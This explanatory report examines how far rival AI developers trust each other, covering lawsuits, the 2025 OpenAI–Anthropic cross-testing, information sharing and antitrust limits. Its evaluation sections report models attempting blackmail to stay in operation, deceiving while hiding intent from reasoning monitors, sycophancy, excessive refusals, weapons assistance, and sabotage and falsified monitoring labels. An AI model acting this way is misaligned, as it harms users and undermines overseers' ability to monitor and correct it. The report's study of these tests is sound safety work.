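Neither side disputes that OpenAI's founders thought the nonprofit structure was important, that the company later needed more money than that structure could attract, and that it then changed the structure. These facts matter to a rival weighing a safety promise from OpenAI, because a promise to delay models would come under the same financial pressure. Musk's case also shows that courts are a weak way to enforce such promises. He had given tens of millions of dollars and could point to a charitable purpose, but he got no ruling on whether anyone had broken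 a promise. A competitor with only a public statement would have weaker grounds to sue.

The suit is probably more informative about Musk. A developer considering a joint safety agreement with xAI has to allow for a disagreement ending in years of litigation, with its executives' private messages as exhibits. That gives it a reason to write down and share less.

### xAI's trade-secret suit

xAI sued OpenAI in September 2025, alleging that its rival had hired away engineers who took confidential information with them, including source code. This charge matters to safety cooperation because inspections and joint tests give outsiders a closer view of a company's work. A company that thinks a rival steals secrets will see such steps as more costly.

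xAI's lawsuit against OpenAI failed twice at the earliest stage. In February 2026 Judge Rita Lin dismissed the complaint but allowed xAI to try again. "Notably absent are allegations about the conduct of OpenAI itself," she wrote, as quoted in the Daily Journal's *xAI's lawsuit against OpenAI dismissed with leave to amend*. She thought xAI might have claims against a couple of its former employees but had alleged nothing to show that OpenAI induced them to steal or that they used stolen secrets once they worked at OpenAI. xAI then asked for a six-month pause to investigate. Lin refused, saying it should have investigated before it sued, according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Denied Pause to Investigate in Tossed Suit Against OpenAI* (2026).

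The new complaint focused on Xuechen Li, a former senior engineer at xAI, and on a presentation he gave while OpenAI was recruiting him. xAI said OpenAI wanted secrets about Grok 4 because OpenAI was behind in reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding good results. OpenAI replied that Li never worked for it and that it never acquired any xAI secrets. Li, whom xAI is suing separately, denies wrongdoing.

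On June 15, 2026, Lin dismissed the case with prejudice, which means xAI can't file it again, and said that continuing would be "futile". Claims Journal's *Judge Dismisses Musk's xAI Trade Secret Lawsuit Against OpenAI* (2026) reports that she found xAI had failed to show that OpenAI induced Li to reveal anything confidential, or that its engineers knew he might have done so. Employers routinely ask candidates about past work, and a ruling for xAI could have made any of them liable for asking. *OpenAI wants its legal fees from xAI, while Apple comes for OpenAI* (Stanciuc, 2026) adds that the complaint at most described OpenAI passively receiving information, which the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act doesn't treat as misappropriation.

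xAI gave notice of an appeal to the Ninth Circuit on July 13. Hours later OpenAI asked Lin to make xAI pay more than $1 million in legal fees, arguing that the case "should never have been filed".

The two court defeats are quite different as evidence. Musk's claims reached a jury and failed on timing, so they might have been right. Lin found that xAI's factual allegations did not amount to misconduct by OpenAI. Unless the appeal succeeds, xAI's suit should barely lower a third company's trust in OpenAI. Stanciuc also reports that Apple sued OpenAI over trade secrets a few days before the fee request. That accusation is also unproven, but it deserves more attention than another one from Musk would because it comes from a different accuser.

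### When a lawsuit is a costly signal

A company's willingness to pay for a lawsuit doesn't by itself show that it has a real grievance, because legal fees are the same for sincere and insincere plaintiffs. Sincere plaintiffs do, however, have a better chance of winning.

Suppose a suit costs 3 and a win is worth 20. A plaintiff with a real grievance has a 50 percent chance of winning, so suing is worth 10 − 3 = 7, while one with a baseless claim has a 5 percent chance, so suing is worth 1 − 3 = −2. Only the plaintiff with a real grievance sues, so the suit is good evidence against the defendant.

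If the suit also brings a benefit of 4 whatever the result, because it unsettles the rival's investors or discourages staff from leaving, the baseless suit is worth 2. Both kinds of plaintiff then sue, and an observer learns nothing from the filing. If a court would also impose a penalty of 3 for losing a suit brought in bad faith, the baseless suit is worth about −0.85, and filing is informative again.

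OpenAI says both of Musk's suits are tactics of this kind. Its lawyer called the first a "hypocritical attempt to sabotage a competitor", according to WNYC's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*, and pointed out at trial that Musk sued only after founding xAI. In the second case, OpenAI argues that xAI wanted to discourage its employees from joining a rival, according to the Daily Journal's *OpenAI seeks $1M in fees, accuses xAI of bad-faith trade secrets suit* (2026). Jeremy Kahn of Fortune, whom Goldman quotes, had long assumed that in Musk's case "the lawsuit itself was the whole point".

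In Musk's favor, he did give the money, and he asked for the damages to go to charity rather than to himself. But breaking up OpenAI's for-profit arm would have helped xAI enormously, so a plaintiff who cared only about xAI might have asked for the same thing. His motives were probably mixed, which is enough to make the filing weak evidence.

The settlement with Apple suggests a tactical motive. Musk's company had also brought an antitrust suit against Apple and OpenAI over their deal to build ChatGPT into the iPhone. Law360's *OpenAI Wants To See Details Of SpaceXAI's Deal With Apple* reports that the company settled with Apple in September 2026 but kept pursuing OpenAI. Apple may simply have offered acceptable terms, but OpenAI is the defendant that competes directly with Grok.

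American courts already ask something close to the economists' question when they decide who pays the legal fees in a trade-secret case. Mondaq's *OpenAI Fires Back* explains that most courts find bad faith only if the claim had no reasonable basis and the plaintiff had an improper motive. The Fourth Circuit, which covers several eastern states, does not find bad faith if the claim had some chance of success. These tests protect sincere plaintiffs who lose, as a useful penalty must. But the sum at stake, a million dollars, is unlikely to deter a company of SpaceX's size from suing a main competitor.

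### Anthropic and OpenAI, February and March 2026

The quarrel between Anthropic and OpenAI began with advertising and stayed out of court. Anthropic ran Super Bowl advertisements in which a chatbot interrupts its personal advice to pitch a product. OpenAI was the obvious target because it was about to test advertising in ChatGPT. Goldman reported in March that Altman called the campaign "clearly dishonest" and accused Anthropic of "doublespeak". Altman said OpenAI would never run advertisements in that way.

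The second dispute was much more serious. Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use Claude without limits on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. On February 27 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said he was declaring the company a "supply chain risk", which threatened its business with military contractors. The same day, OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal, and Amodei wrote the memo to his staff that leaked the following week. Besides writing about Altman's character, he called OpenAI's messaging "safety theater" and many of Altman's comments "straight up lies".

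Both men then backed down a little. Altman admitted the deal had "looked opportunistic and sloppy", and OpenAI amended it to rule out intentional domestic surveillance of Americans. He also said publicly that the label on Anthropic was bad for the industry and the country. On March 5, the day after the leak, Amodei publicly apologised for the memo's tone. He said he had written it within hours of the announcements, on a difficult day, and that it did not reflect his "careful or considered views".

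Amodei's angry memo to employees is good evidence that he distrusted Altman, and in one respect better evidence than a press release, since he was not writing it to win over the public. The contract amendment is mixed evidence on whether Altman deserved that distrust. It suggests that the original terms left a gap, as Anthropic's side had said. But it also shows that OpenAI tightened the contract within days under criticism, and a rival that responds to criticism is easier to cooperate with.

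The memo may have done more damage to Altman's trust in Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, since Altman now knew how little Amodei trusted his word. The effect seems to have been limited, because six months later Altman still backed Amodei's call for a slower pace.

The advertising dispute was the easier one to resolve, because anybody with a ChatGPT account can see how OpenAI presents its advertisements. If outsiders can check an accusation about conduct, it will be confirmed or refuted in time, so even a careful accuser risks being shown to be wrong. Outsiders have no comparable way to test accusations about character.

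### Accusations of distillation

American developers have also accused Chinese developers of distilling their models without consent, which usually violates the terms of service. Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, and developers routinely do it with their own models to make smaller ones.

OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had evidence of the Chinese company DeepSeek doing this with its models. In February 2026 it repeated the charge in a memo to a committee of the US House of Representatives, which said that people linked to DeepSeek had found ways round its access restrictions. Later that month Anthropic published figures. It accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude:

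| Company | Exchanges with Claude, as Anthropic alleges |
|---|---|
| MiniMax | More than 13 million |
| Moonshot AI | More than 3.4 million |
| DeepSeek | More than 150,000 |

DeepSeek, the best known of the three, accounts for less than 1 percent of the total. Anthropic said it identified the companies from internet addresses, data about the requests and, in some cases, information from other firms. It also said that MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release.

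DeepSeek had answered the earlier charge when the journal *Nature* reviewed its R1 model in 2025. It told the reviewers that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning from OpenAI's models. It acknowledged that the web pages used in training contained a good deal of text from those models, so R1 could have picked up some of their knowledge indirectly. DeepSeek gave that reply a few months before Anthropic made its allegations, and it doesn't cover them. When the White House took up the issue in April 2026, China's embassy in Washington objected to the suppression of Chinese companies and said that China takes intellectual property seriously.

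These accusations deserve more weight than the insults because they name companies, give numbers, describe a method and draw on the accuser's own records. They are not proof, because Anthropic did not release the underlying data and both American companies stood to benefit. Evidence that Chinese models rely on American ones strengthens the case for tighter controls on chips and model access, which would hold back their competitors.

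Distilling competitors' models also isn't confined to China. When Musk testified against OpenAI in spring 2026, the company's lawyer asked him whether xAI had distilled its models. Musk said that AI companies generally do this to one another and, when pressed, answered "partly". If he is right, a distillation charge mostly shows that the accused company will break a competitor's terms of service when it benefits from doing so. That doesn't establish that the company would break a safety agreement, though a cautious developer might not want to take the risk.

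American companies often give Chinese competition as the reason they can't slow down. Anthropic's figures, if correct, suggest that these companies would lose less to China by pausing together than the gap of 6 to 12 months implies. A company that improves partly by copying the leaders will itself slow down when the leaders stop releasing better models, at least once it has learned what it can from the existing ones. The argument is weaker if the Chinese companies can keep advancing on their own research, and the number of exchanges doesn't show how much they depended on Claude.

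### Renting from an accuser

In February 2026 Musk wrote that Anthropic's AI was "misanthropic and evil". When Anthropic published its distillation figures less than two weeks later, he accused Anthropic of stealing training data itself. Fortune reported that by early May Anthropic was renting his data centre. Musk said he had spent time with Anthropic's senior staff and been impressed.

The two companies agreed to the lease after Musk's hostile posts in February, which suggests that his public hostility is a poor guide to what his companies will agree to, and that Anthropic's managers knew this. In the invented example, the lease is a reason to think that he accuses reliable and unreliable companies at similar rates. If he does, any one accusation is little evidence about whether the company is reliable.

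The lease could have a less friendly explanation. Musk signed it while the trial against OpenAI was under way, and the spare computing power helps Anthropic, OpenAI's closest competitor. His feud with OpenAI could have led him to sign despite his feud with Anthropic.

Anthropic took a little more risk than just relying on Musk's wish for rent, because it was putting its work on a competitor's machines. The competitor might in principle try to look at that work or cut off access in a dispute. But Anthropic could limit the risk with encryption and a contract, and it would notice within minutes if the machines stopped. By contrast, if xAI broke a promise to train its next model more slowly, Anthropic might not find out for months.

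## What did OpenAI and Anthropic learn by testing each other's models?

In June and July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's models, and both published their findings on August 27. OpenAI (2025) described this cross-lab evaluation, in which rival developers test each other's models, as the first of its kind. The exchange had a less obvious commercial purpose than Anthropic's rental of xAI's machines the following year, when Anthropic was short of computing power.

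### What each company gave the other

OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, the models that powered ChatGPT at the time. o3 and o4-mini are reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. The Claude models can also do this, and OpenAI mostly left reasoning on.

All six models were already on the market, and each company tested the other's through an API, the interface that lets a customer's software send requests to a model. Each gave the other more than ordinary customer access by relaxing some safeguards outside the model, because these would have interfered with the tests. *OpenAI co-founder calls for AI labs to safety-test rival models*, a TechCrunch interview with OpenAI's Wojciech Zaremba, described this as special access to versions with fewer safeguards.

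Each company chose the tests it ran on the other's models. Both used tests they had built for their own purposes, with few changes, and also ran them on their own models for comparison. Both reports came out on the same day. OpenAI doesn't explain in its report what the two had agreed about publication, so outsiders can't tell whether either company could see the other's draft or object to a finding.

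Neither company gave the other access to unreleased models, so the tests didn't include GPT-5, which OpenAI launched in early August. Anthropic also left out o3-pro, which it said was "not compatible with the API that our tooling best supports", according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI–Anthropic cross-tests expose jailbreak and misuse risks*. Some of Anthropic's tests require writing the first words of a model's answer, which OpenAI's API doesn't let outside users do. Neither company could see through an API how the other had trained its models.

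### What OpenAI found in Claude

Claude did best in tests of whether a model keeps to its developer's instructions when a user tries to override them. In one test, OpenAI hid a password in a model's system prompt, which holds the developer's standing instructions, and tried to trick the model into revealing it. Opus 4, Sonnet 4 and o3 all scored a perfect 1.000. When a user pressed a model over several turns to break its standing instructions, both Claude models resisted slightly better than o3. That comparison favours Claude, because OpenAI's testers had developed the attacks on OpenAI's own models and reused them unchanged.

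The scores also needed some interpretation. In one test, the system prompt told the models to speak only in poems, and a simulated user then described a friend's severe allergic reaction. Every model dropped the poetry and gave medical advice. The test counted this as a failure, though OpenAI considered it the right response.

Claude did less well against jailbreaks, which are attempts to get a model to provide forbidden content. OpenAI put 60 forbidden questions to each model, each in about 20 disguised forms, and an automated grader scored the answers. On the most harmful tenth of attempts, o3 and o4-mini scored higher than Claude. OpenAI's staff then read a large selection of the errors and concluded that most of this gap came from the grader's mistakes. In one case, a landlord asked for a polite way to keep out elderly and disabled tenants. Opus 4 told him to judge everyone by income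 and rental history, and the grader marked that answer as giving in to the request.

One real weakness was that both Claude models often answered harmful questions phrased as history. They listed effective ways of promoting racism "in the past", while o3 and o4-mini refused. But o4-mini did answer when asked how restaurants used to fool health inspectors.

The largest difference was in how the models handled questions they might get wrong. OpenAI asked them for facts about real people and short answers to hard trivia questions, without web access. The Claude models refused up to 70 percent of the time. On music trivia, Sonnet 4 refused 81 percent of questions and Opus 4 refused 62 percent, while both refused 33 percent on history. OpenAI's reasoning models refused far less often. On the questions about people, o3 gave more than twice as many fully correct answers as Claude, but it also made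 up more.

On the trivia questions, the ratio of right answers to wrong ones was about the same for o3 and the two Claude models. If two models are each right half the time when they answer, a model that refuses 70 out of 100 questions gets 15 right and 15 wrong, while one that answers them all gets 50 right and 50 wrong. OpenAI considers a refusal better than a mistake, but it said that Claude's refusals limited its usefulness. With web access, all the models score extremely well on these questions, so the results are weak evidence about ordinary use.

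OpenAI also tested for scheming, which covers lying, cheating on a task and deliberately underperforming. It used 13 artificial situations it had designed with Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, and ran each 100 times. In one, the model had to promise a supervisor never to use a tool that would have helped it greatly. Sonnet 4 and o3 schemed least, while Opus 4 (with reasoning on) and o4-mini did noticeably worse. Overall, there was almost no difference between the two companies' models. When o3 planned to lie, it usually stated this plainly in its reasoning. Opus 4 tended to avoid such explicit wording even when it went on to deceive, which would make it harder to monitor.

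### What Anthropic found in OpenAI's models

Anthropic focused on what a model might do in long, unusual conversations. Claude-based agents generated thousands of simulated interactions, and a separate investigator agent ran 50 investigations of about 100 turns on each model. Researchers also hand-built fictional scenarios that gave a model a reason to do harm.

*Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* reports that Anthropic found no model egregiously misaligned. Anthropic judged o3 better aligned than its own Opus 4 on most measures. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini looked worse than the Claude models, chiefly because they were much more willing to help simulated users do harm. They gave detailed help with making drugs, developing biological weapons and planning terrorist attacks, and a direct request was often enough. heise's *Jailbreak or drug lab?* puts more weight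 on users repeating their requests or giving flimsy excuses, such as claiming to do research to prevent harm.

Every model showed sycophancy, meaning it flattered users or agreed with them too readily. In the most worrying cases, the models at first pushed back on simulated users' paranoid or delusional beliefs but later agreed with them. Opus 4 and GPT-4.1 did this most often. All the models would also attempt blackmail to stay in operation if a scenario gave them a clear opportunity and a strong incentive.

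Anthropic also found excessive refusals in OpenAI's o3, which refused inappropriately in about 4 percent of Anthropic's extreme edge cases, compared with less than 1 percent for Sonnet 4. Each company therefore found the other's models too cautious at times, OpenAI when it asked for facts and Anthropic when it asked for help in difficult situations.

Anthropic acknowledged two ways these tests may have been unfair to OpenAI. It relied heavily on Claude to summarise and score the results, which could introduce bias. It also ran most of the tests in a format that didn't follow OpenAI's recommended practice, which may have put OpenAI's reasoning models at a disadvantage.

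### What the companies did with the results

The companies have since replaced all six models, so the scores are now mainly of historical interest. OpenAI didn't dispute Anthropic's findings. It said the weaknesses Anthropic found generally matched its existing research priorities, and that GPT-5 had improved on flattery, made-up answers and misuse. GPT-5 came out within weeks of the tests, so the tests probably contributed little to those improvements.

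OpenAI also valued Anthropic's less conventional scenarios, such as those about spirituality, bizarre behaviour and whistleblowing, because they tested its models outside the areas it prioritises. OpenAI reported that its automated grader misjudged every model, but misjudged Claude's answers more often because the grader handled blunt refusals better than tactful redirections. A company that tests only its own models could easily miss a fault like this.

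In a statement quoted by heise, Anthropic said that OpenAI's findings had helped it understand its models' limits and that testing OpenAI's models had improved its own tools. However, Crouse (2025) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Stress-Tested Each Other's AI* that Anthropic expected joint efforts to be only a small part of its safety testing. It preferred to publish its test materials for anyone to use, which requires no agreement with a rival.

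### Anthropic cuts off OpenAI's access

On July 29, 2025, between the tests and the reports, Anthropic revoked OpenAI's access to Claude through the API. OpenAI's technical staff had been using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, ahead of the launch of GPT-5. An Anthropic spokesperson told Wired that this was "a direct violation of our terms of service" (quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Revokes OpenAI's Access To Claude Over Terms of Service Violation*). Those terms bar customers from using Claude to build a competing product.

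OpenAI had also connected Claude to its internal tools and systematically compared it with its own models. The comparisons covered coding, creative writing and Claude's responses to prompts about self-harm, defamation and child sexual abuse material, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic blocks OpenAI from accessing Claude models over alleged contract breach*. TechCrunch's *Anthropic cuts off OpenAI’s access to its Claude models* reports that OpenAI described its use as "industry standard" and said it respected Anthropic's decision to cut off its access. Anthropic said it would keep access open for benchmarking and safety evaluations.

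Both companies say the withdrawal was unrelated to the joint tests, according to Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025). That is plausible, since they published the results together four weeks later. By Anthropic's account, OpenAI was breaking one agreement with it while keeping another. Anthropic punished the breach without ending the safety work, so a safety agreement can survive the breach of a commercial one.

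But the dispute also reveals a problem for any future exchange, because a safety test and a competitive comparison use the same access and can involve the same questions. If a rival asks Claude about self-harm, Anthropic can't easily tell whether the rival is looking for dangers or trying to make its own product better than Claude. An exemption for safety evaluations therefore depends on some trust in the tester's purpose.

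### How much trust did the exchange require?

Both companies risked little beyond embarrassment, since any paying customer could already study these models, though not with the safeguards relaxed. OpenAI risked even less because it had replaced its flagship with GPT-5 by the time the reports appeared, and could point to the new model if the results were bad.

Either company could have cheated by rigging its tests, by training its own models on its rival's answers, or by publishing its rival's faults and holding back the other half of the exchange. Publishing on the same day removed most of the temptation to release only one half. Training on the rival's answers was probably the most valuable way to cheat, but a dishonest company could do much the same with an ordinary customer account, as Anthropic later accused three Chinese developers of doing.

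Both companies seem to have acted in good faith. Anthropic reported that o3 was better aligned than Anthropic's own most capable model. OpenAI reported that most of its models' lead on the jailbreak test came from errors in its grader. Few outsiders would have noticed if OpenAI had left that out, so the disclosure is better evidence of trustworthiness than the praise in either report.

A company that expects to do well needs less trust to take part. Suppose looking good in a rival's report is worth 2, looking bad costs 3, and the company learns something worth 1 either way. Taking part is then worthwhile if the company has at least a 40 percent chance of looking good. These numbers are invented, as are the following ones:

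| Company | Chance of looking good if the rival tests fairly | Chance if the rival rigs the tests | Trust needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong results | 80 percent | 20 percent | 33 percent |
| Middling results | 50 percent | 20 percent | 67 percent |
| Poor results | 30 percent | 20 percent | No level is enough |

Trust here means how likely a company thinks its rival is to test fairly. A company with strong results should take part even if it thinks its rival will probably cheat. OpenAI was arguably close to that position with o3, since Anthropic's findings on OpenAI's reasoning models matched what OpenAI had found internally. It had more to fear from tests of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which it already knew were easier to jailbreak.

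Agreeing to such a test is therefore better evidence that a company is confident in its models than that it trusts its rival. It is also weak evidence of whether the company would take harder cooperative steps, such as matched delays.

### The agreement that fell through in 2026

Exchanging unreleased models as a next step could have let each company warn the other about a dangerous model before its release, but each would have had to reveal what it was about to launch. The two companies discussed a more modest arrangement, and in September 2026 The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI* reported that they had come close to an agreement before the spate of security incidents involving OpenAI's technology.

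*报道：OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试*, a summary of that report by the Chinese financial news service 华尔街见闻, gives the main terms. The agreement would have been legally binding. Each company would have used API access to test the other's models for vulnerabilities and dangers. The tests would have covered only models already on the market, and both sides promised not to keep the other's data.

The proposed access was much like the access in 2025, but it would have been governed by a contract instead of run as a pilot. The promise to delete data suggests that the companies took the risk of distillation seriously, but it would have been difficult to enforce because neither could easily check what the other had deleted.

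*OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* (Ehsan, 2026) quotes coverage saying that the talks reached the contract stage before the companies abandoned the deal "for unknown reasons". Ehsan, who writes for investors, suggests possible obstacles but gives no evidence that any of them ended the deal. One is that a tester with access to a model's answers could use them to distil the model. Another is legal liability. If a rival warns a company in writing about a danger and the company ships the model anyway, the warning is evidence that the company knew about the danger. Elon Musk, who floated a similar testing scheme at a conference, said that "the liability in that case would be enormous".

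Liability is a real problem, but it is worst for unreleased models, which this agreement left out. A company could still face legal trouble if it ignored a warning about a released model and kept selling it. Rivals outside the agreement would have no record of such warnings, so Ehsan thinks a rule for everyone would work better than a voluntary deal.

Distrust may also have played a part. The companies fell out publicly in February and March 2026, and The Information's sources placed the talks in 2026 without giving a month. If the talks failed because of that quarrel, personal mistrust can block even a low-risk agreement. If they began after it, the companies were more willing to work together than their leaders' statements suggested. Without the dates, the failure is weak evidence either way.

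The two companies don't appear to have concluded the deal since. On September 15, 2026, OpenAI said it was working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind on steps to address AI safety, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026). Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, said those contacts had been going on for several weeks, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Says It’s Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026). This shows that the companies were talking, but not that they had agreed to test each other's models again.

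### Testing rivals without an agreement

No comparable exchange involving Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI has become public. Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's AI chief, called cross-testing "the smartest safety idea in months", and Musk's proposal would presumably cover xAI. But they give up nothing by endorsing the idea until they offer a model for testing.

Anthropic has kept testing its competitors' models without a mutual exchange. An October 2025 study listed on its *Alignment Science Blog* put more than 300,000 queries to models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI to see how they handled conflicts between values. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026), by researchers from Anthropic, the UK's AI Security Institute and other organisations, describes frontier models from several developers sabotaging code, assisting fraud and falsifying the labels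 used to monitor AI.

One-sided tests like these can find many of the same faults as the 2025 exchange without requiring any trust. But the tester has to work with whatever safeguards its rival leaves on, and the rival can cut off access. One-sided tests also don't let either company see the other keep a promise.

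## What other safety work do rivals share, and what does competition law allow?

Rivals share safety information more regularly than they run joint tests, which take two willing companies and a lot of staff time. They share it mostly through the Frontier Model Forum, a nonprofit that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. Amazon and Meta joined later, and the Forum still had six members in June 2026, according to its director Chris Meserole's testimony to Congress (Meserole, 2026). xAI isn't a member, and neither is any Chinese developer.

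### What Forum members tell each other

In March 2025 all the members signed an agreement to share information about risks from frontier models. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* describes it as voluntary, narrow in scope and open only to members. Settling that scope and the legal protections took experts and lawyers about a year. The agreement covers:

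- vulnerabilities, such as jailbreaks and other ways round a model's safeguards;
- threats, meaning attempts to break into or manipulate models, and who may be behind them;
- capabilities of concern, such as a model's ability to help make biological weapons, mount cyberattacks or act autonomously.

A company gives up little by describing a jailbreak to a rival, especially once it has fixed the problem. It gives up more by warning a rival that an unreleased model has a dangerous new ability, because the warning reveals how far the company has got and perhaps that a line of research works. Sharing jailbreaks therefore belongs on the lowest step of the ladder of cooperation, while sharing information about capabilities can rank as high as letting a rival test an unreleased model.

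Members seem to use the agreement. The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* from February 2026 reports that they had shared the information the agreement covers, including collections of jailbreaks. The Forum has used this information to write guidance on requests about biology and cybersecurity that could have harmless or harmful purposes. But the update gives no numbers and no example of a warning that led a company to change a model. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025), a survey of the legal questions, noted that very few details of the mechanism were public. Some secrecy is sensible when the subject is how to break safeguards, but outsiders can't tell whether all six members contribute or only one does.

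In principle, regular sharing needs very little trust. Suppose that when a company shares a report, it loses 1 and the recipient gains 5. In a single swap, each company does better by keeping its report back, whatever the other does, so the swap is a prisoner's dilemma. If the companies swap reports every week, each stops when the other stops, and each values every round at 0.9 times the one before, the trust threshold is only about 3 percent. But this assumes that each can see the other holding back. A company that never hears about a jailbreak doesn't know that its rival knew about it, so sharing could shrink unnoticed to reports that companies lose nothing by sharing.

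The clearest public sign that rivals use the Forum to share information concerns distillation, a form of copying that American developers accuse Chinese developers of. In April 2026, Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported that the three companies were exchanging information through the Forum to detect it. This is weak evidence of trust, because each company benefits when its rivals have good defences, even if they give nothing in return. A copier that Anthropic blocks can turn to OpenAI, and the resulting model competes with all three companies. The work also protects revenue at least as much as safety.

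In its February update, the Forum said it planned to try sharing with frontier developers outside its membership. In a May paper, the Frontier Model Forum (2026) called for clearer frameworks and protections for companies that share.

### From private talks to a standards body

OpenAI disclosed on September 15, 2026 that it had been in talks with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The talks therefore probably began in August, after the attack on Hugging Face and before Amodei published his call for a slower pace. In late August, OpenAI and Anthropic also signed an open letter with other companies that predicted more frequent and more complicated AI cyberattacks (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Signing such a letter takes little effort and commits a company to nothing. Weeks of talks take somewhat more effort, but a company could take part without intending to change anything.

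The talks produced a plan. The Straits Times reported in *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) that the companies were considering a self-regulatory body modelled on the one that oversees American brokers. By September 24 they had a tentative name for it, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, and hoped to launch it by early 2027 without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. Stan (2026) explains in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that the companies originally wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order won too little support inside the administration.

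In *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, the financial journalist 李 relays more of The Information's account of the AI safety organization that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are working to set up. It would support outside testing before release, write rules for reporting accidents, explain how companies should carry out their existing safety promises, and accredit auditors. The working group had not decided whether the organization should also test models itself, as a centre in the US Commerce Department already does. The White House had told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before it would do more.

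This would help companies reach the third step of the ladder, opening to outside inspectors, because common rules would remove most of the exposure a company faces if it opens up alone. Much depends on enforcement powers, which the plan leaves undecided. The plan is also limited evidence about trust, since the companies had a strong outside reason to agree.

### The cryptography statement of December 2026

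On December 5, 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI published the same statement on their websites. Researchers at each company, working separately and testing unreleased models, had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The newer "post-quantum" standards, designed to withstand quantum computers, don't share these weaknesses.

On December 2, the US National Security Agency had urged organisations to upgrade their encryption faster, citing what AI companies had told it in private, and eight technology companies backed the call. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes the December 5 statement as an attempt to calm fears after seemingly mixed messages. The government issued its own statement the same day.

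The two companies agreed on an account of their findings. Both had told the US government and consulted it about what to disclose and when. Both now plan to move their systems to the new standards in the first half of 2027, years earlier than previously planned, and to strengthen the safeguards that stop their models from helping with new attacks. They didn't name the affected algorithms and are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery.

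Each company's secrecy is useful only if the other also keeps quiet, because either could publish an attack that both know. This makes the restraint similar to a matched delay, the fourth step of the ladder, but each company risks much less. A company that stayed silent while its rival published would lose scientific credit but no ground in the race to build better models. Withholding the dates also keeps the public from learning who found the attack first, which removes one reason to break the silence.

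The episode is weaker evidence of trust between the companies because the government was involved. Publishing an attack would have angered Washington, so each company could expect fear of that reaction to restrain the other. It is also unclear from the statement whether either company has shown the other its methods. Outsiders can partly check at least one of the statement's promises, since anyone who connects to a company's public servers can see which encryption they support.

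### What American antitrust law forbids

Cooperation so far has stayed low on the ladder, and the companies often point to antitrust law as a reason. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, bans agreements between companies that restrain trade. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) explains that courts treat a few kinds of agreement, such as fixing prices or dividing up a market, as illegal whatever the reason for them. Courts judge most others by the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm.

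A joint pause is legally difficult because it looks like an agreement to limit output, which courts regard as a classic restraint of trade. Even if the motive is safety, it may be unlawful. In a 1978 case, a society of professional engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to unsafe structures, and the Supreme Court rejected the argument. One contributor to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), a collection of antitrust experts' opinions, thinks this precedent arguably stops the authorities from weighing safety benefits against lost competition.

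Section 1 applies only to agreements, so a company is free to slow down on its own, but it can be hard to tell a company's own decision from an agreement. In its charter, OpenAI promises to stop competing with, and start assisting, a safety-conscious project that comes close to building AGI before it does. Felstead argues that stopping might count as OpenAI's own decision, but assisting would need the other company's consent and could therefore be an illegal agreement.

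These principles suggest roughly the following legal risk at each step of the ladder:

| Step | Legal risk | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing threat information | Low | It limits neither prices nor output |
| Testing each other's models | Low for released models, less clear for unreleased ones | Early access can reveal a rival's plans |
| Common rules for outside inspectors | Usually low | The risk grows if the rules shut out competitors |
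| Matching delays | High | It looks like a limit on output |
| A joint slowdown | High | It is a broader limit with no fixed end |

The law is therefore harshest on the steps that also need the most trust.

### Proposals to change the rules

The law has recently become less clear. In December 2024 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which both enforce antitrust law, withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors. The guidelines had described "safety zones" for agreements unlikely to do harm. Andrew Ferguson, who now chairs the FTC, voted against withdrawing them.

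Felstead proposes bringing the guidelines back with explicit protection for safety research. Congress could also exempt companies that share information on risks from frontier models, as the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 did for companies that share information on cyber threats. Another law requires courts to judge registered research ventures under the rule of reason and protects the ventures from triple damages, but it excludes agreements that restrict output. Felstead would amend it to allow pauses that respond to a specific danger, have a time limit and undergo outside review.

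Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff have proposed a narrower measure, an exemption from competition law for sharing data on biological threats, cyberattacks and Chinese espionage. *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety* (Kitson, 2026) reported in September 2026 that the exemption had been added to a defence bill. It would cover only the most limited form of cooperation and leave joint delays as legally risky as before.

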